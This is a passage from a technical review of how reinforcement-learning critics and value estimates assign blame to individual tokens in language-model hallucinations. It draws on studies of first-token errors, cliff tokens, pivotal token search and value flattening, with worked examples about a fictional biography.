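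In the other four-fifths, the first token was acceptable and the answer went wrong afterwards, as in "Adam Levine" for "Adam Smith". Llama-3.1-70B produced 610 of its 1,659 wrong answers this way. The onset is "Levine", but the model could have committed to the singer when it wrote "Adam", or even earlier. When the second token already departed from every accepted answer, entropy after the first token averaged 3.19 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.43 for the largest (zero would mean certainty). This suggests that the small model typically still had many continuations open after the first token and committed at the second, while the large model had usually almost settled on the wrong name after the first.

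The four-fifths figure needs some caution, because an acceptable first token does not always mean the model was close to the right answer. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that "Sir" and "Saint" begin many different names. Their method accepts "The" whenever some form of the right answer starts with it, and "The" was among the most likely first tokens for their two smallest Qwen models. Their scoring also accepts any response that contains the right name, so "George Washington Carver" for "George Washington", one of their examples of a late error, would count as correct.

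They also had a 9-billion-parameter model answer in full sentences, so that the answer came several tokens into the response. The token with the highest entropy was the first token of the answer in only 20% of 500 responses, so entropy is a poor guide to where the answer begins. The paper gives conflicting figures for how probable the right answer was in the sentences that turned out wrong. The main text reports an average probability of 0.77 at the point where the model gave its answer, while an appendix puts it near zero.

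Sok and colleagues tested the importance of the first token more directly by starting each response with the first token of the right answer and letting the model finish. For answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token alone was enough to correct more errors than all longer hints combined. A plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy.

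Some of these corrections may be lucky guesses. Anyone told that the 1900 Olympics took place in a city beginning with "P" might say Paris. To test this, Sok and colleagues gave models either the right first token or a wrong one of the same type and similar probability. The models continued the right one more confidently in 60% to 67% of comparisons, against 50% by chance, so the right first token probably helps them retrieve something they have learned. How much it helps also depends on how the model divides words into tokens. In Llama-3.1-70B, this hint raised accuracy by 20 percentage points in English but only 9 in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. The first digit of a year would presumably be a weak hint for the same reason.

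*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title, shows that correcting the first token often doesn't correct the whole answer. The researchers edited the models' internal state as the models generated the first token. This produced the right first token in 83% to 93% of failures, but the right whole answer in only 31% to 38%. Even a short factual error can therefore begin at the first token of the answer or at a later one, so a rule that always assigns the error to the first token would often be wrong.

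### Recovering from a wrong start

If early tokens commit a model to a fabrication, it should be hard to steer the model back. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, with 61 prompts. The model completed each prompt 20 times, and for 27 prompts it produced at least two correct and two fabricated completions. For example, it continued "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with "Naypyidaw", which is correct, and sometimes with "Yangon".

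For 23 of the 25 prompts that Akarlar analysed, the model's probabilities in correct and fabricated runs diverged right after the first generated token. This is weaker evidence for early commitment than it seems, because two runs with different first tokens will nearly always have different probabilities for the second, whether or not the difference is related to truth.

The main experiment used activation patching, which copies a model's internal activations at one layer and one token from one run into another. Activations from a fabricated run turned a correct run into a fabrication in 87.5% of trials, but activations from a correct run corrected a fabricated one in only 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that a model easily starts fabricating but has difficulty recovering.

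Each figure comes from 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts, so the two figures correspond to 21 and 8 successes. Each is also the best result from 28 layers. The averages over all layers were 68.5% and 16.0%. In further runs at the layer that gave 87.5%, patching a single token corrupted only 58% to 67% of correct runs.

The experiment also lacks a baseline for the corruptions. When Akarlar resampled the prompts without any patch, the model gave a correct completion only 10.4% of the time, which is a fair baseline for the rescues. If the model usually fabricates on these prompts anyway, many of the "corrupted" runs might have gone wrong without the patch. The imbalance could reflect how often a small model gets these prompts wrong, so it is at best suggestive evidence that a false start prevents the model from recovering.

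### Errors without a first false token

Fourteen of Akarlar's prompts contained a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", and thirteen of these led to both correct and fabricated completions. One completion that counted as fabricated described the river's effect on local and regional climate. The real Amazon has such an effect, so the completion contains no error span. The model's mistake was to leave the prompt's false premise unchallenged. The correct completion also left the premise unchallenged at first, beginning with "it is called the Amazon River" before denying that the river flows through Europe. The two completions differ in whether the model ever corrects the premise, which it could have done at many points.

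Another 22 prompts asked about things that do not exist. All 20 completions about an invented "Treaty of Borgovia" were fabrications. The first detail about the treaty starts at a particular point in the text, but any other detail there would have been just as false. A truthful response would have to say that there is no record of such a treaty, so it makes sense to blame the choice to describe it.

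An invented citation is similar. Suppose Moreau's biography cites "Dupont (1988), *A Life of Ada Moreau*", a book that does not exist. There are real authors named Dupont and real books from 1988, so no single word is false, and changing any one word would not make the citation true. An annotator would probably mark the whole reference, which puts the onset at "Dupont", but "Martin" would have been no better. The model went wrong when it began a citation without a source to cite. A wrong title for a real dissertation is different, because it can be compared with the true title to find the first token where they differ.

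Errors can also follow from earlier errors. Suppose the model has learned correctly that Moreau graduated at 22, but wrongly writes that she was born in 1947. It might then write that she graduated in 1969, when the true year was 1965. It is clear where the second error begins, but the model calculated that year correctly from the first wrong one. If training penalized "1969" as heavily as "1947", it would partly be discouraging the model from staying consistent.

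Such chains may not be common in short answers based on documents. Itkin found that in RAGTruth an unsupported token follows a supported one only 0.44% of the time, but follows another unsupported one 90.7% of the time. Predictions hardly improved when they used tokens further back than the previous one, or when they came from a model in which each error raises the chance of later ones. However, these responses average only about 120 tokens, and the labels do not record whether one error caused another. In a long biography or chain of reasoning, an early mistake can affect more of the later text.

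A fabrication is most likely to have a definite beginning when it is an error in a detail with only one right value, such as a year, surname or capital city, and the model was unsure of that value. Careful labelling can then place the onset within a token or two, and the commitment point is usually at the onset or shortly before it. If the model was confident of the wrong value from the start, the onset is just as clear to a reader, but the error was already determined before the response began. For invented treaties and citations, penalizing the first false token would mostly teach the model to invent a different treaty or citation.

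## Which tokens exact values would blame

Value-based training can blame a false token only if the expected reward falls at that token, and even a perfect critic would not guarantee that it does. Suppose a critic gives the exact value of every prefix in Ada Moreau's biography, and the reward is 1 if the biography contains no false claims and 0 otherwise. Where the value falls then depends on what the model knows.

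### A year the model knows and a year it guesses

The model has written "Ada Moreau was born in Lyon". It ends the sentence there with probability 0.6, and otherwise writes "in" and gives a year. For simplicity, we treat the year as one token and assume that everything else in the biography is sure to be right, so ending the sentence has a value of 1.

If the model does not know the year, it might guess correctly 5% of the time. The value after "Lyon" is

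$$0.6\times 1+0.4\times 0.05=0.62$$

Writing "in" lowers the value to 0.05, and writing "1947" lowers it to 0. The advantage of "in" is therefore −0.57, while that of the false year is only −0.05, because the value was already close to 0 before the model wrote the year.

If the model gets the year right 90% of the time, the value after "Lyon" is 0.96. It falls to 0.90 after "in" and to 0 after "1947", so "in" gets −0.06 and the false year gets −0.90.

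Exact values thus locate the start of the error when the model would probably have given the right year. When it was unlikely to give the right year, they assign the blame to the word that committed it to giving a year. Penalizing that word may be better for training, since a model that can't reliably give the year should leave it out, but this doesn't identify the false word.

The difference also affects what the model learns. The average push on a token's logit across many samples is the token's probability times its advantage. For the guessing model, the push on "in" is 0.4 × −0.57, or about −0.23. The correct year has an advantage of +0.95 but appears in only 2% of biographies, so its average push is about +0.02. Training therefore mostly teaches this model to leave the year out, and the model learns the correct year only slowly.

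### Confident errors

The value before a token is an average over everything the model might write next. If a token has probability $p$, and the alternatives have an average value of $V_{\text{alt}}$, then

$$V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})=(1-p)\left(V_{\text{alt}}-V(s_{t+1})\right)\le 1-p$$

A token that the model had a 98% chance of writing can lower the value by at most 0.02, however false it is. Suppose the model has learned from a bad source that Moreau was born in 1947, and writes that year 98% of the time. The false year gets almost no blame, and "in" gets nearly all of it, just as when the model was guessing.

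If the user asks directly for the birth year and the model always answers, no earlier choice is to blame either. The value is at most 0.02 from the first token, so no token before the year can lower it by more than that unless the value rises first. An exact critic would not locate the mistake, even though a reader could find it at once.

### How λ spreads the blame

These one-step differences are the training weights only when $\lambda=0$. With a higher $\lambda$, generalized advantage estimation also includes later drops in value in a token's weight. The table gives the weights for the biography that says "1947", still with exact values and assuming the model was certain to write "Lyon".

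| Token | Guesses, λ = 0 | Guesses, λ = 0.95 | Guesses, λ = 1 | Knows, λ = 0 | Knows, λ = 0.95 | Knows, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" | 0 | −0.59 | −0.62 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.96 |
| "in" | −0.57 | −0.62 | −0.62 | −0.06 | −0.92 | −0.96 |
| "1947" | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Later text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $\lambda=1$, every token gets the final score minus the value before it. When the model would usually get the year wrong, the false year gets a much smaller penalty than the true words before it. Even when the model would usually get the year right, "Lyon" gets a slightly larger penalty than "1947".

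The weights are still right on average, because "Lyon" gets +0.38 in the 62% of the guessing model's biographies that score 1. But anyone who took the most heavily penalized token in a single response to be the error would pick the wrong word.

At $\lambda=0.95$, a fall in value also penalizes the tokens before it, and the penalty halves about every 14 tokens going back. A paragraph of true statements just before an error would share much of the penalty. Only a $\lambda$ near 0 confines the penalty to the token where the value falls, but that setting relies most on the critic.

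### What successes and failures have in common

For a reward of 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives another description of the tokens that exact values blame. Take all the ways the model might continue from the prefix $s_t$, and sort them into successes and failures. Let $P(a_t\mid\text{success})$ be the share of successes in which the next token is $a_t$, and define $P(a_t\mid\text{failure})$ in the same way. Then

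$$V(s_{t+1})=V(s_t)\,\frac{P(a_t\mid\text{success})}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad 1-V(s_{t+1})=\left(1-V(s_t)\right)\frac{P(a_t\mid\text{failure})}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Dividing one equation by the other removes the policy's own probability. Taking logarithms, and writing $\text{logit}\,V$ for the log-odds $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$, gives

$$\text{logit}\,V(s_{t+1})-\text{logit}\,V(s_t)=\log P(a_t\mid\text{success})-\log P(a_t\mid\text{failure})$$

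Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, prove this identity and build a critic on it.

In the example, 3.2% of the guessing model's successes (0.02 out of 0.62) and all of its failures continue with "in". The logarithm of 0.032 is −3.43, which equals the change in the value's log-odds from 0.49 to −2.94. For the model that knows the year, 37.5% of successes continue with "in", and both sides of the equation are −0.98.

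Under the identity, a token loses value if it is more common in failures than in successes from the same prefix, as "in" is, whether or not the token itself is true. A word that states nothing false can therefore be blamed for a fabrication that the model has not yet written.

The false year never appears in a success, so its log-odds fall to minus infinity whether or not the model knew the year. If a checker misses 1% of false years, the figures become finite. The guessing model then loses 3.27 at "in" and 1.83 at "1947", a much more even split than with plain values, where "in" loses 11 times as much. The model that knows the year loses 0.98 and 6.80. Log-odds therefore make a hopeless guess more visible, but PPO weights tokens by plain value, where the same fall is

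$$V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)=V(s_t)\left(1-V(s_t)\right)\frac{P(a_t\mid\text{success})-P(a_t\mid\text{failure})}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The factor $V(s_t)$ is close to zero once the model has committed itself to guessing, and it shrinks the blame on the false year.

### Counting claims instead of flawless biographies

The reward considered so far requires every claim in the biography to be correct, so the blame for an error depends on where it occurs and whether an earlier claim was wrong. Suppose a biography contains ten claims, each with an independent 80% chance of being right. Its value at the start is 0.11. An error in the first claim lowers the value by at most 0.11, while an error in the last claim, after nine correct ones, lowers it by 0.80. If the biography already contains an invented prize, its value is 0, and a later false birth year gets no blame.

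Rewarding each claim separately removes this dependence. The blame for the birth year then depends on the payment for true and false claims:

| Reward | Guesses: "in" | Guesses: "1947" | Knows: "in" | Knows: "1947" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if no claim is false, otherwise 0 | −0.57 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.90 |
| +1 per true claim, −1 per false claim | −0.54 | −0.10 | +0.48 | −1.80 |
| +1 per true claim, 0 per false claim | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.54 | −0.90 |

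With a penalty for false claims, most of the guessing model's blame still falls on "in", while the model that has learned the year now gets positive credit for giving it. Without a penalty, a guess can't lower the reward and might raise it, so even the guessing model gets a little positive credit for starting one. The log-odds identity does not apply to the summed rewards, because it requires a reward of 0 or 1, but the one-step difference still equals the advantage.

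Exact values also assign blame sensibly when one error follows from another. If the model works out Moreau's graduation year from her birth year, the drop in value at "1947" already includes the expected penalty for writing "1969" later, so "1969" itself gets little or no blame.

### When the checker misses the error

If a checker catches a random 30% of false years, every fall in the example shrinks to 30% of its size. The guessing model gets −0.17 for "in" and −0.015 for "1947", and the model that knows the year gets −0.27 for "1947". The blame stays on the same tokens but is harder to detect against the noise.

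A consistent mistake by the checker is worse, because an exact critic would pass it on. Suppose the checker always accepts 1947, perhaps because a popular website gives that year, and the guessing model writes it 30% of the time. The value after "in" is now 0.35, the 30% plus the 5% of guesses that are correct. Writing "1947" raises the value to 1, so the false year gets +0.65, the same credit as the true one.

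### Pivotal tokens

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Microsoft used sampled values, which approximate the exact ones, to make training data for its phi-4 model. Its "pivotal token search" compares the chance of a correct answer before and after a stretch of text. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the search splits the stretch in two and repeats the comparison on each half, until it reaches single tokens. This takes less compute than testing every token, but it can miss a fall and a rise in that chance that cancel out within the same stretch.

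In one illustration, GPT-4o solves a mathematics problem that it gets right 31% of the time. Sampling 529 continuations after each token gives an estimate of the chance of success from that point. The word "negative" sharply raises this chance. A later token, "(a", lowers it by at least 0.2, although the response still ends with the right answer. Training on the whole response would have reinforced "(a" along with the other tokens.

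The report notes that pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one algebra problem, the model could either multiply both sides of an equation by each denominator or cross-multiply. Both methods are valid, but this model was more likely to reach the right answer by cross-multiplying. The first method had a lower sampled value because of what the model tended to do next.

Microsoft's researchers turned pivotal tokens into pairs of better and worse next tokens and trained phi-4 to prefer the better ones. They used mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks, and kept only questions that the model got right between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare outside that range. This filter would exclude most questions that the model can only guess at. To reduce hallucinations, they used different data that taught the model to refuse questions it could not answer.

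### Cliff tokens

The most detailed measurements come from Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*. They took seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and had each write one answer to each of 230 mathematics problems, from school exercises (GSM1K) to competition questions (MATH500 and AIME 2025). After every token they sampled 64 continuations and recorded the share that reached the right answer, $\hat p_t$. They called a token a cliff if

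$$\hat p_{t-1}-\hat p_t>0.1+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{64}+\frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{64}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference, so the threshold rises where the estimates are noisier. In practice, the smallest fall that counts as a cliff is 0.18. The search found 709 cliffs in 358 of the 1,610 answers.

Ko and colleagues tested whether these tokens mattered by sampling new continuations of wrong answers from just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, 60% of continuations were correct without the cliff token and 23% with it. This comparison covers only 21 answers, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 23 to 50 percentage points. On MATH500, the same model scored 54% without the token and 27% with it.

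Of the answers with at least one cliff, 32.4% were still correct, and 47.2% had more than one cliff. In an AIME problem, Qwen3-4B's chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Neither token was the arithmetic error, a miscalculated value of 443. The chance recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself. In other cases the cliff occurred at the error, as when Llama-3.1-8B wrote a second 7 instead of a 3 while factorizing 1,092.

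Some of the cliffs cannot be real falls in value. Ko and colleagues sort the cliffs by how certain the model was of the token. In one category, which makes up between 9% and 48% of each model's cliffs, the model had given the token a probability above 99%. Such a token can lower the exact value by at most 0.01, far less than the 0.18 required for a cliff. About 200 of the 709 cliffs are in this category. Because the continuations used the same sampling settings as the original answers, these cliffs must come from sampling noise or another artefact of the procedure.

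Noise could plausibly explain some of the cliffs because the method makes so many comparisons. If the true chance of success stays at 0.5, random variation alone will produce a cliff at about one token in 300. Every detected fall was at least 0.18, but for Gemma-3-4B on MATH500 the average difference in new continuations was only 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. The large differences for Llama-3.1-8B show that many cliffs are real, but any single flagged token could still be noise.

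Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) examined this noise in *Forking Fast*. They had two 8-billion-parameter models reason through 100 multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge and reasoning test, and tracked how the likely final answer changed over each response. The estimates fluctuated with 20 samples at each point but became smooth with hundreds, apart from sharp changes at a few places. The error shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as expected if the small fluctuations were mostly chance.

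They also reduced the number of samples needed by pooling those from neighbouring points between detected jumps. With 30 samples at every fourth token, pooling worked about as well as tripling the number of samples. However, it did slightly worse than the raw data around the largest jumps, which matter most for assigning blame.

Ko and colleagues' measurements took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about two and a half hours per answer. The computation grows with the square of the answer's length, because a longer answer has more prefixes to test and more text to generate from each. For a biography of 200 tokens, 64 continuations per token would require generating about 1.3 million tokens. Checking only every fourth token takes less computation, but it found just 41% of the cliffs. Ko and colleagues attribute this to quick recoveries between the checked tokens, although false detections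 would disappear in the same way.

They also trained three models to prefer a different token at each cliff. Accuracy improved more with cliffs where the model had been uncertain than with those where it had been nearly sure. They attribute this to the difficulty of changing a probability close to 100%, but if the near-certain cliffs are mostly noise, the models also had little to learn from them.

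### Sampled values on factual questions

All of Ko and colleagues' evidence comes from mathematics, where a model can notice an error and correct it before giving a final answer. A biography fails as soon as it includes a false year, unless the checker ignores claims that the model later withdraws. Their data does include a case similar to the guessed birth year. In 30 wrong answers to AIME problems, Llama-3.2-1B's chance of success never reached 0.05, and there were no cliffs.

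The closest measurement on factual questions comes from Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They had GPT-3.5 answer questions from seven tasks, including HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. At each position in a response, they tried every alternative token the model gave a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers. This took about a million tokens per response.

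One question required identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common final answer until the model wrote "Mia", the first token of "Mia Sara". From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. The model later made a second false claim, that Sara had appeared in the film, but this hardly changed the distribution of final answers. With a reward for the right final answer, exact values would have assigned blame to the start of the first false claim and almost none to the second, as in the example of the model that knew the birth year.

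A statistical test found at least one such abrupt change in only 32% of the HotpotQA responses and 43% of those from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. In the rest, the model had usually favoured one answer from the start, so if that answer was wrong, the value was low throughout. A change does not always lower the value, since the model can switch from one wrong answer to another. Some changes also began at seemingly harmless tokens. In one mathematics problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

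Short factual questions give a rough idea of how often the false token would get the blame. An answer is very unlikely to be right unless its first token is acceptable, so the probability that Yeom and colleagues measured for acceptable first tokens is roughly an upper limit on the value before the answer begins. That probability was below 0.2 in 53% to 84% of wrong answers, depending on the model. In those cases, the first token of the answer could not have lowered the value by much more than 0.2.

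Yeom and colleagues also found that accuracy rose steadily with this probability, which suggests that the probability tracks the true value reasonably well. But they did not use random sampling, as reinforcement learning does. Random sampling also produces errors on questions that the model usually gets right, and exact values would assign a large share of the blame for those errors to the false token.

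Model size has two opposing effects on how much value can be lost at a wrong token. In the larger instruction-tuned models, more of the errors began with a substantial probability on the right answer, which leaves more value to lose. But when these models produced a wrong first token, they also gave it a higher probability. The average probability of that token rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, which lowers the maximum possible loss from 0.69 to 0.43 on average.

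Some prompts have almost no value even before the response begins. Akarlar reports that 13 of the 61 prompts produced only fabrications, although the paper's categories add up to 15: nine prompts about things that do not exist, five about ordinary facts and one with a false premise. With no successes in 20 attempts, such a prompt probably has a value below 0.14, so exact values would assign little blame to any token in the response.

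## Which tokens trained critics blame

During training, the blame comes from a critic's predictions, so a fall in the exact values helps only if the critic predicts it. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) look most closely at where a critic's predictions fall. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with PPO, rewarding correct final answers, and examined the critic's value at each token of the model's solutions. The value fell when the text reached a contradiction, when the model resorted to guessing or listing cases, and when it had used many tokens without much progress. It did not fall at the earlier mistake that led to the contradiction. The value rose when the model verified a result, but not at the steps that had produced it.

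This evidence is thin because Wu and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, show two solutions to competition problems, and do not report how often the pattern occurred. They attribute the pattern to the critic's objective, which is to predict whether the final answer will be right, not whether the current step is.

That would explain a value that stays high at a mistake the model is likely to fix, but it doesn't explain the later fall. Suppose a mistake will make the answer wrong unless the model finds it. The exact value after the mistake is then the chance that the model will find it and go on to answer correctly. Reaching the contradiction makes this more likely, so the exact value should rise there. If the critic's value falls instead, the critic had probably not registered the mistake. (A fall could be correct if the mistake was harmless and the contradiction only wasted tokens.)

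### Good predictions at the last token

The same critic was good at predicting whether a finished answer was right. Wu and colleagues used its value at the last token as a confidence score on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The score's smoothed calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, was 0.061, compared with 0.160 for the confidence GPT-5 stated in its own answers. The critic also gave a right answer a higher value than a wrong one 88% of the time.

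The critic, trained only on mathematics, did worse on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The model got 3.1% of the questions right, and the critic's calibration error was 0.665. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, the critic gave these mostly wrong answers an average value of about 0.7. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones 73% of the time, so some of its ability to tell them apart carried over from mathematics.

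*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) distinguishes between detecting that an answer will fail, estimating the value of each prefix, and localizing the step where the answer fails. The BeyondAIME result is about detection. A critic could do equally well on it by judging only the complete answer, and its earlier predictions would then give no information about where the mistake was.

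### Does the critic move in the right direction?

Wang and colleagues, whose log-odds identity appeared in the previous section, tested a basic requirement for localization, that the critic's value should fall when the chance of success falls over part of a response. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with PPO. At each of five checkpoints, the model wrote eight responses to each of 64 problems. They chose nine points in each response, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and sampled 128 continuations from each point to estimate the chance of success there. They checked whether this estimate and the critic's value moved in the same direction between neighbouring points, leaving out intervals where the estimate did not change.

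A critic that guessed the direction at random would be right half the time. More generally, suppose the sampled value rises in a share $p$ of the intervals and the critic's value in a share $q$, with no connection between the two. They agree in a share

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

of the intervals, which is 50% if either $p$ or $q$ is 50%.

The critic's values moved in the same direction as the sampled values 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. The second figure could arise even if the critic had not learned to raise its values at mistakes. If sampled values rose in 60% of intervals and the critic's values rose in 30%, unrelated changes would match in direction 46% of the time.

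In one response, the model correctly stated that $\sin^2 x=0$ when $a=0$, then falsely claimed that the only solution is $x=0$. The sampled value fell by 0.992, from almost certain success to almost certain failure, while the critic's value rose by 0.036. With $\lambda=0$, exact values would assign nearly all the blame to this part of the response, while the critic's values would assign it a little positive credit.

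Because of sampling noise, even an exact critic would not score 100% on this test. The difference between two sampled values has a standard error of up to 0.06, so some of the small changes will have the wrong sign. Wang and colleagues therefore ran another comparison, with the policy held fixed, and kept only changes larger than one standard error. A standard critic scored 51.2% (95% confidence interval 49.6% to 52.7%), so noise in the smallest changes does not explain the poor result. Their redesigned critic scored 53.9%.

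Each interval covers about a tenth of a response, which can be hundreds of tokens, so the test doesn't directly measure how well critics assign credit to single tokens. But a critic that can't distinguish passages that helped from passages that hurt is unlikely to locate the harmful token within one.

### Value flattening

Critics may get the direction wrong so often because their predictions hardly change within a response. Li, Yan and colleagues call this value flattening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and estimated values at 19 points in each of 64 responses, using 128 to 256 sampled continuations per point. These estimates often changed sharply from one point to the next, while most changes in the critic's predictions were close to zero. During training, the critic became better at telling right responses from wrong ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

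Chen, Dong and colleagues tested how well a critic predicts the value of a prefix compared with the simple average used by GRPO. They took about 5,000 prefixes from the responses of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to 1,000 mathematics problems, and estimated each prefix's value from 20 continuations. They then compared these estimates with the critic's predictions and with the average score of 40 responses to the same problem. The table shows the average error of each method.

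| Method | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for the problem | 0.164 | 0.215 |
| Critic, new responses | 0.161 | 0.220 |
| Critic, responses it had trained on | 0.152–0.158 | 0.198 |

On new responses, the critic was no better than predicting one number per problem. It did slightly worse than the average on the multiple-choice science questions, which are closer to factual recall than the mathematics is. Some of the error comes from the reference values, because with only 20 continuations, sampling noise could give even a perfect critic an average error of up to about 0.09. That leaves considerable room for improvement.

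### Why critics become flat

Part of the explanation is in the critic's training target, which at $\lambda=1$ is the final score $R$ for every token. Let $v_t$ be the critic's prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ its average over the $T$ tokens of the response. We can split each error into two parts:

$$v_t-R=(v_t-\bar v)+(\bar v-R)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the response gives

$$\text{mean}\left[(v_t-R)^2\right]=(\bar v-R)^2+\text{mean}\left[(v_t-\bar v)^2\right]$$

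The cross term disappears because deviations from an average add up to zero. The first term on the right is smallest when the critic's average prediction over the response is right. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so any variation adds to the loss.

Suppose the model gets Ada Moreau's birth year right 90% of the time but has wrongly written "1947" in this biography. The exact value is 0.9 just before the year and 0 just after it. The score is 0, so the average squared error of the exact values over these two prefixes is 0.405. A critic that predicted 0.45 at both prefixes would have an average squared error of only 0.2025 on this biography, but its predictions would not fall at the false year.

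Flat predictions are still not the best overall. Among ten such biographies, nine would have the right year. Exact values would give an average squared error of 0.045 over all ten, while predicting 0.9 everywhere would give 0.09. But most prefixes appear only once in the critic's training data, and the only way to fit a single response perfectly is to predict its score at every token. The variance term therefore pushes the critic towards flat predictions unless the data outweigh it.

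Li, Yan and colleagues also point to the overlap between neighbouring prefixes. A critic's last layer typically computes its prediction as $v_t=w\cdot h_t$, where $h_t$ is the network's internal representation of the prefix and $w$ is a set of learned weights. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $w$ is

$$2(v_t-R)\,h_t$$

Prefixes that differ by one token tend to have similar representations, so their gradients point in nearly the same direction. Li, Yan and colleagues confirmed this in the trained critic and found that the similarity declined as the tokens got further apart. In the biography, an update that lowers the value after "1947" will also lower it after "in", the word before it. Hundreds of similar updates from one response move the critic's predictions up or down together. When the researchers trained the critic on only three or four widely spaced tokens per response,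 its predictions followed the sampled values more closely, which supports their explanation.

They also looked for flattening outside language, in the game FrozenLake. An agent crosses a slippery grid, so its movements are partly random. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for falling into a hole or running out of time. The value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from there, so the researchers could compare the critic's predictions with the true values. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the predictions became smoother and less accurate.

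The game shows that flattening also happens outside language models, but it does not isolate the cause. A larger grid has more squares to learn about and longer routes to the goal, so the critic may just have needed more training.

*Bringing Value Models Back* proposes a different cause, the limited expressive power of a critic that must produce its estimate in one step. This is plausible in mathematics, where checking a claim can take several steps of reasoning. It is compatible with the other two explanations, since a critic that can't detect a mistake has no basis for changing its prediction there.

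### Where a flat critic puts the blame

A perfectly flat critic has a simple effect on the training weights. Suppose it predicts 0.5 at every token of a 200-token biography that scores 0. All the one-step differences are zero until the last token, where the difference is the score minus the prediction, or −0.5. Generalized advantage estimation then gives a token $k$ places before the end a weight of $-0.5\,\lambda^k$. If "1947" is the tenth token, the weights are:

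| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1947", 190 tokens before the end | 0 | −0.00003 | −0.5 |
| True text, 14 tokens before the end | 0 | −0.24 | −0.5 |
| Last token | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With a flat critic, every token gets the same weight at $\lambda=1$, much as in GRPO. At $\lambda=0.95$, most of the blame goes to the closing words of the biography, regardless of their content, and the false year gets almost none. Real critics are not perfectly flat, but this effect may be one reason PPO did much worse at $\lambda=0.95$ than at $\lambda=1$ in the *DeepSeek-R1* comparison.

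*Le Critique* (2026) advises against a low $\lambda$ in language model training because it lets the critic's errors bias the update. At $\lambda=1$ those errors only add noise to the basic update, but Li, Yan and colleagues point out that the noise can still matter in a batch of ordinary size. They also note that when PPO reuses a batch, the critic's errors can change which updates PPO clips. A flat critic can therefore be safe at $\lambda=1$, but it will not provide finer credit than a single score.

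### Tests against marked errors

Models trained only on final outcomes can sometimes find mistakes that people have marked. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, adapted a reward model, a network that learns to score finished responses from pairs in which one response is preferred to the other. Nikulkov trained the model's output at every token to predict its own final score, much as a critic does, and added a term that discourages abrupt changes in these predictions between neighbouring tokens. Unlike a PPO critic, which learns from the responses of a changing policy, the model learned from a fixed collection of responses.

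Nikulkov tested it on *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of mathematics solutions in which annotators have marked the earliest wrong step, if there is one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with a mistake and accuracy on solutions without one. An 8-billion-parameter version trained on mathematics averaged 44.9 out of 100, scoring 68.9 on school problems and 28.3 on the hardest set. A version trained on general preferences averaged 23.7, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with labels for each step averaged 73.5.

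Outcome scores alone can therefore teach a model to trace some mistakes to the right step, at least in easier mathematics. Step labels usually help a lot, although some models trained with them scored below 30. It isn't clear how much of Nikulkov's success would carry over to a critic trained alongside a policy. When Nikulkov used the reward model as the critic in PPO, with $\lambda=1$, the resulting language model was about as good as one trained with an ordinary critic.

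*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a reward learned from expert solutions more directly, using the largest one-step fall in reward to predict where the mistake is. In the example shown, the reward falls sharply at the first wrong calculation, $12-\frac{2}{3}(12)=4$, but later tokens also receive penalties.

Nikulkov also gives examples closer to factual recall. When a response listed the Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the predicted score fell sharply at the wrong number and then partly recovered. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the score fell when the response added that Rome is known as the City of Love. But it also fell at first when the response correctly added that Rome is known as the Eternal City, and at the harmless opening words "It is". The model had apparently learned to give short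 answers higher scores, so a fall in the score did not always indicate a false claim.

### The missing test on factual errors

No published study appears to have compared drops in a critic's value estimates with annotated spans of factual error. Snel and Oh's work on RAGTruth used such annotations, but to test entropy and other measures computed from the model's probabilities. *KCTS* (2023) trains a token-level scorer whose output resembles a value, but its training labels switch from 1 to 0 at the first hallucinated token, so the labels already mark where the error begins.

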